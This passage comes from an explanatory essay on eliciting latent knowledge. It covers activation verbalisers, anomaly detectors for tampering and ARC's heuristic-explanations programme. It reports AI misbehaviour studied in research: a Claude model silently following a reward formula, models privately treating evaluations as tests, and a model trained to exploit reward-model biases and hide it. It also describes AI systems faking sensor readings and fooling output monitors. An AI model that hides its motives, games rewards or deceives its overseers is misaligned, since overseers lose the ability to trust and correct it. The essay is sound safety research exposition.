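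Building the reconstructor from the predictor could be a major problem for ELK. Given a list of the actions in a plan, the reconstructor might infer that they lead to tampering, and so recover the right activations from a passage that never mentions tampering. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the passage replaces the compressed code in an ordinary autoencoder. Such a code only has to let the reconstructor find the right vector, not show a person why that vector matters.

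### Checking the passages

The passages contain many false statements. For example, the passage for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant while the reconstructions improved. Broad claims about a text's subject were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several nearby positions were also more reliable. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

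These checks work because anyone can compare the claims with the text. Claims about what the target has worked out are harder to check, so the researchers tested whether changing them changed the target's behaviour. In one experiment, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a formula elsewhere in the prompt rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the passages did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the passages, reconstructed the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This shows that the passages had captured something that affected the model's choice, although the formula was also visible in the prompt.

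The researchers also looked for signs that the model represented a situation as a test, even when it didn't say so. By this measure, the model seemed to represent the situation as a test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those it never said so. The measure fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic, and it changed as expected when they pushed the activations towards or away from "this is a test". This is good evidence that the measure tracks a real internal difference, but it doesn't show how strongly the model "believes" it is in a test.

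The most demanding trial used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in the models that score AI answers. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent investigated the model using the verbaliser, some of whose passages mentioned the study by name. The agent sometimes traced the model's behaviour to these biases without seeing any of the training data.

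The verbaliser was a copy of the model with the planted motive, so its weights already contained information about the study. Li and colleagues had shown that a reader can report facts that it has learned but the target hasn't. A true statement from the verbaliser therefore doesn't prove that the activation contained that information, though an auditor who only wants to discover the motive may not care which model supplied it. There is some evidence that the activations mattered, since verbalisers trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them. Researchers could separate the two sources by using a verbaliser made from the model before the motive was planted. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that this is feasible, because such systems lost little accuracy when applied to lightly fine-tuned versions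 of the model they were trained on.

Reconstruction hasn't made question-and-answer training obsolete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbaliser into an oracle by training it on the LatentQA data. It did better than a model trained only on that data, but a model first trained to predict earlier words often did about as well and required less compute. Rewording a question also changed the oracles' scores by up to ten points.

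### A translator or a simulator?

Training an Activation Oracle favours a simulator. The training answers come from texts, from people who labelled texts, or from a language model that wrote the instructions, so an oracle could score well by recovering the text and answering as the labeller would. The reconstruction method rewards translation more strongly, but it starts from another model's guesses about the text and can succeed partly by quoting. The results on planted facts show that current readers do more than simulate a person reading the prompt, because they recover some information that isn't in the prompt and that they never learned.

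But people wrote all the planted facts in ordinary words and could have labelled every one. The test closest to an unfamiliar concept used invented countries and foods, and the LatentQA readers scored zero on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can represent some things, such as what triggers a hidden behaviour, in a form it can't put into words.

Li and colleagues suggest testing whether a reader translates by using inputs to which the reader and the target would respond differently, and checking whether the target's activations change the reader's answer. A version for the vault could use two copies of a predictor and invented code words. Experimenters would fine-tune one copy to learn that "marl" in a plan means a device will fake the camera's picture and "tove" means routine cleaning, and the other copy to learn the opposite. They would train the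 reader on the original predictor, using only ordinary plans that people can label, and then ask it about the same coded plans in both copies. In every plan, a guard looking at the screen would say that the diamond is safe.

A reader that relied on the text would give the same answer for both copies, so it would be right exactly half the time. A reader that repeated the guard's opinion would also be right half the time, because it would always answer "safe". Only a reader that used the difference between the two copies' activations could do better. If the reader did no better than half, the experimenters could train a linear probe on correct labels for some coded plans and test it on others, to check whether the activations contained the answer in a readable form.

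Even a perfect score would not show whether the reader could report something nobody has a name for, because people and both copies already share the idea that the camera's picture is fake.

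## What can be done when a case is unlike the labelled ones?

A reporter has to report whether the diamond is safe even when a plan is unlike anything in its training data. The SmartVault's owner could ask for less, such as a warning that the picture on the screen has an unfamiliar cause. Researchers have also tried to rely less on a reporter's guess by analysing the predictor's computation mathematically or by building a predictor that already uses human concepts.

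### Is the diamond on screen for the usual reason?

In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano proposed looking for cases where a model produces a familiar output in an unfamiliar way. The owner first collects trusted cases in which the screen shows the diamond and the diamond is really there. An algorithm then looks for an explanation of why the predictor's weights, given inputs of this kind, produce such a specific pattern across millions of pixels, in which the views from different cameras agree and the diamond hardly changes from one moment to the next. When the predictor forecasts a diamond for a new plan, the algorithm checks whether the same explanation still applies, and the owner rejects the plan if it doesn't.

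Suppose the predictor simulates physics, and the explanation is that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. A robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but the explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms wasn't stable. It would fail even if the robber left an atom-for-atom copy. A diamond normally stays the same because small disturbances can't move its atoms out of place, whereas this swap is a huge disturbance engineered to leave the arrangement unchanged.

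This requires much less of people than translation does. The owner doesn't learn that a swap took place, or how it was done, and doesn't need a word for the method. In principle, the alarm would also work for an attack that relied on an undiscovered fact about transistors.

### How rare does a bad reason have to be?

A real predictor may reach the same forecast in many ways. It may also assign tampering a small probability on the trusted cases, even if none of them involves tampering. The best explanation of its forecasts would then include tampering, and the algorithm would have no way to identify the bad parts of the explanation.

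Christiano's answer is to pick a number ε that is larger than the total share of bad reasons. He calls a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect on the trusted cases. A new case passes only if every plausibly good set accounts for it. As an invented example, suppose the predictor's probability of a diamond on screen divides up like this:

| Reason | Share on the trusted cases |
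|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 90% |
| A locked door stops the thief | 9.7% |
| A trapdoor stops the thief | 0.2% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.1% |

If ε is 0.5 per cent, a plausibly good set has to cover 99.5 per cent. No set without the locked door covers that much, so a plan that relies on the door passes. A set without tampering covers 99.9 per cent, so the algorithm correctly flags tampering. But a set without the trapdoor covers 99.8 per cent, so the algorithm flags the trapdoor too. Lowering ε to 0.15 per cent would stop it from flagging the trapdoor, but only an owner who was sure that tampering had a share below 0.15 per cent could safely do that.

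Christiano considers false alarms of this kind mild and manageable. He is more worried about defences that play no part in the trusted cases.

### New defences and new tricks

If nobody tries to steal the diamond in any trusted case, it usually appears on screen in those cases because nobody touched it. A clever new defence against a thief then differs from the trusted cases as much as tampering does, and the detector may flag both. If it does, the owner would lose the plans that make a powerful system worth having.

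Christiano suggests using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted cases, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond. When a new defence stops a thief, the explanation for their agreement needs a new step from the defence to the diamond's safety, and can then reuse the familiar steps from the diamond to the sensors. When a thief fools both sensors, the explanation needs a new step to each sensor and doesn't involve the diamond.

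The algorithm would therefore look for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately but for as little as possible of the agreement between them. After an honest defence, any explanation of the separate readings has to involve the diamond, so it also explains why they agree. After tampering, an explanation can account for each reading without explaining the agreement, and the algorithm raises the alarm.

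Whether this works depends on what counts as an explanation, and ARC put the idea aside until it had a better answer to that. The method might also classify some honest cases as tampering. For example, if a thief attacks both sensors and the system has to defend each one, the explanation again needs a new step for each sensor.

### Distance from the trusted cases

Nobody has an algorithm that finds such explanations in a real language model, so experimenters have used simpler statistics. Mallen and colleagues tried this on their quirky models, which make systematic errors when the prompt names Bob. For each question, they put the outputs of the probes at every layer into one list of numbers, x. They fitted a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution to the lists from Alice's easy questions, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. They then scored each new question by its Mahalanobis distance from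 the mean:

distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

This distance accounts for which numbers normally go together. Suppose there are only two layers, and for trusted questions their probe outputs each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. A question that scores 2 at both layers is at a distance of about 2.1. One that scores 2 at one layer and −2 at the other is at about 8.9, because trusted questions almost never produce such a disagreement. Bob's questions might well produce one, since the middle layers tend to follow the truth and later layers sometimes follow the false output.

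The detector had no examples from Bob to learn from, but in Mallen and colleagues' tests the best versions separated his hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. They were nearly perfect on most subjects, but scored only 0.75 to 0.90 on regional capitals, science questions and authors, where the models behaved less differently for the two names. The 0.95 isn't comparable with the 0.79 that the best probe reached on Bob's hard questions, because the probe had to give the right answer and the detector only had to detect that Bob was answering.

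### More names, weaker results

A detector might do that by responding to Bob's name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. They fitted their detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with names not used in the fitting. On Mistral 7B, detection was worse or no better with the extra names on every subject except modular addition, which supports the suspicion that earlier detectors had relied partly on the names.

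With the new names, the Mahalanobis distance of the activations themselves had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. The averages over all the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried varied widely by subject:

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Is the city's population above 30,000? | 0.91 | 0.49 |
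| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Is the review positive or negative? | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of Llama's scores are near 0.5 because there was little to detect. On the hemisphere and implication questions, Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for the two groups of names in the test. It had learned to do so on the population and review questions, but the detectors still did no better than chance on them.

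Detectors that could also learn from the unlabelled test questions did better. The best averaged 0.94 on Mistral but only 0.79 on Llama. Llama is the more capable model, so detection might get harder as models improve, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend. Training a detector this way for the vault would require collecting unfamiliar plans before judging any of them, which doesn't help when even one theft is unacceptable.

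An alarm from these detectors also isn't evidence that the answer is wrong. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector separated the two groups of names about as well on questions where the answer was the same for both groups (0.83) as on questions where it differed (0.79). This fits the aim of detecting a different route to the answer.

### Where should the owner set the alarm?

Even with a perfect AUROC, the owner wouldn't know which plans to reject. Suppose easy honest plans lie at distances of 1 to 4 from the mean, hard honest plans at 6 to 7, and plans that involve tampering at 8 to 10. The AUROC for separating tampering from hard honest plans is 1. But an owner who has seen only the easy plans might set the alarm at 5, and would then reject all the hard honest plans along with the tampering ones. A threshold of 7.5 would reject only the tampering plans, but the owner could find it only by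 measuring some hard plans known to be honest.

Mallen and colleagues report AUROC partly to avoid choosing a threshold, and note that choosing one may be hard when the detector has learned only from easy cases and must accept honest answers to hard ones. The population questions in Johnston and colleagues' data are an extreme example. The correct answer to Alice's easy questions was always "true" and the correct answer to her hard ones never was, so her honest answers to hard questions looked unlike anything the detectors had learned from.

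So anomaly detection replaces the question "Is the diamond there?" with "Is this case different in a way that matters?", and the trusted cases don't fully determine the answer to that either. The owner can avoid this problem by rejecting everything unfamiliar, but would then reject many good plans. Christiano thinks such false alarms are more acceptable in some other uses, such as catching a model that behaves well only during training, because people could review the flagged cases. That assumes people can judge those cases once they know where to look.

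### Explanations that no person has to read

If researchers could say precisely why a predictor produces its forecasts, they wouldn't have to rely on a crude measure of distance. ARC has pursued this since 2022, when it turned almost entirely to its favourite idea from the ELK report, examining the reasons for consistent answers. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes the aim as combining interpretability with formal verification, which checks mathematically that a program behaves as it should. ARC's "heuristic explanations" would be weaker than proofs. For example, they could treat two events as independent until someone found a connection between them.

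ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows why this could be useful. Suppose a detector calls a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If we can tell from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while estimating the chance of a catastrophe by running the whole system would take about 10¹⁸.

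ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations, because an algorithm would use them. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. The algorithm has to be "mechanistic", which roughly means it must never assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has examined, though ARC hasn't formally defined the term.

For example, suppose a model takes 20-bit inputs, and a first analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would put it at 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it counts only the inputs it has checked. If the model outputs 1 on every input, ARC believes there is a short explanation for this, but the estimator can't give the right answer until it has that explanation.

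A thousand correct answers from a reporter on labelled cases would likewise give such an estimator no evidence about the next plan, unless the explanation showed that the same mechanism produced them all. This approach relies less on generalisation from examples than the other responses to unfamiliar cases do.

### What the programme has to deliver

Running a network on n random inputs estimates its average output with an expected squared error of V/n, where V is the variance of the outputs. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that would let a mechanistic estimator be at least as accurate in about the same time. ARC expects the estimator to do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

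Building the explanation also can't take too much compute. ARC hopes to build it during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. In his 2026 account of ARC's work, ARC researcher Mike Winer gives another reason to build it then. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, but someone who had watched each piece of structure form during training might still have an explanation.

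David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that the programme can succeed. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) he points out that some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an explanation of the model has to accept this as a brute fact. But if it also accepts "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it explains nothing that matters for safety. He didn't see how to decide which facts an explanation may accept in this way.

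In the 2026 discussion of Matolcsi's post, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that ARC now aims to explain everything a purely computational system does, and to accept brute facts only about the data, preferably simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The researcher acknowledged that this makes the earlier steps of the programme more ambitious.

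Matolcsi raises another problem. People often explain events by someone's goals, as when they expect food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. The explanation for the diamond appearing on screen could likewise be that a competent AI system wants it to appear there. This is true whether the system guards the diamond in the vault or fakes the picture, so this kind of explanation can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

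Even a perfect estimate of how often the screen will show a diamond wouldn't reveal whether the diamond was there. To solve ELK, ARC would still have to use its explanations to detect anomalies or find some other way to define the bad outcome. A catastrophe detector that judges only the model's outputs isn't enough, because a smarter model could learn to fool it.

### How far has ARC got?

ARC has made the most progress on untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports a method for estimating the average output of simple networks with random weights without running them. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling. ARC compares this to the base case of a proof by induction, where the later steps would have to follow the network through training as it acquires structure. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its methods for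 random networks.

Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it in an estimate. ARC has also spent very little time on real data. He argues that ARC can safely learn about the data from samples, because natural data isn't optimised to mislead anyone, whereas training may have optimised the model to do so. That seems reasonable when the data are users' questions to a chatbot, but less so for the SmartVault, where a powerful search chooses the plans and may favour those that defeat the owner's checks.

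Anomaly detection, the part closest to ELK, is "mostly on the back burner". The hope is to spot good results that arise for the wrong reasons, but according to Winer, nobody has turned this into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He can't say how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic that it is possible.

Besides his 50 per cent odds on a worst-case solution, Christiano gave a 25 per cent chance in 2021 of major progress within a year. A year later, ARC had a new research direction but no adequate definition of an explanation. Some might call that major progress, but whether a solution exists is still unsettled.

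Later estimates have been lower. Matolcsi recalls that people at ARC usually gave their ambitious plans a 10 to 20 per cent chance, which he thought much too high. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's new executive director gives about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The director thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than a 50 per cent chance that finding the explanation is at most a little harder than training the network to produce the behaviour. If the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

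The 2021 figure of 50 per cent was the chance that any solution exists, while the 2026 figure of 10 per cent is the chance that one organisation can reach particular goals in time. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that ARC has become more pessimistic about ELK.

### A predictor that works in statements

A separate reporter would not be needed to interpret activations if the predictor already reasoned in human terms. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its hidden variables could be statements in ordinary language, such as "the diamond is in the room". The owner would then ask for the probability of that statement.

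The argument for honesty is that such a system would treat what people say as evidence to explain. If a guard reports that the diamond is safe, the system has observed only that the guard said so. The diamond may really be safe, or something may have fooled the guard, and a good theory assigns a probability to each. A language model trained to continue text, by contrast, only has to predict the guard's words.

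However, a variable doesn't get its meaning from its name. Consider a theory A, in which "the diamond is in the room" refers to the diamond, and a theory B, in which the same words refer to what a careful observer would conclude. If both theories predict the data D equally well, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B)

The data do not change the relative probability of the theories. The impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues therefore still applies if training favours neither meaning. To avoid it, the system needs a prior that favours the intended meaning. This again raises the question of whether the honest reporter is simpler than the simulator.

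A system that keeps both theories has an advantage over a reporter that settles on one, because it can be less confident when the theories disagree. Suppose A has a weight of 75 per cent and B has 25. For a plan with undetectable tampering, the diamond's chance of being safe is 1 per cent under A and nearly 100 under B, so the combined probability is about 26 per cent. An owner who required 95 per cent would reject the plan. If a plan protected the diamond without tampering, the probability would be high under both theories and the owner would accept it. But if A had a weight of only 1 per cent, the combined probability for the tampered plan would be about 99 per cent, so the owner would accept it and lose the diamond. A neural network that only approximates this calculation might also drop one of the theories.

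This approach requires people to understand the statements they ask about, but not the whole theory behind the answers. It still has to extrapolate from statements people can check to ones they can't. Ontology mismatch would also return if the best available theory used concepts that people lack.
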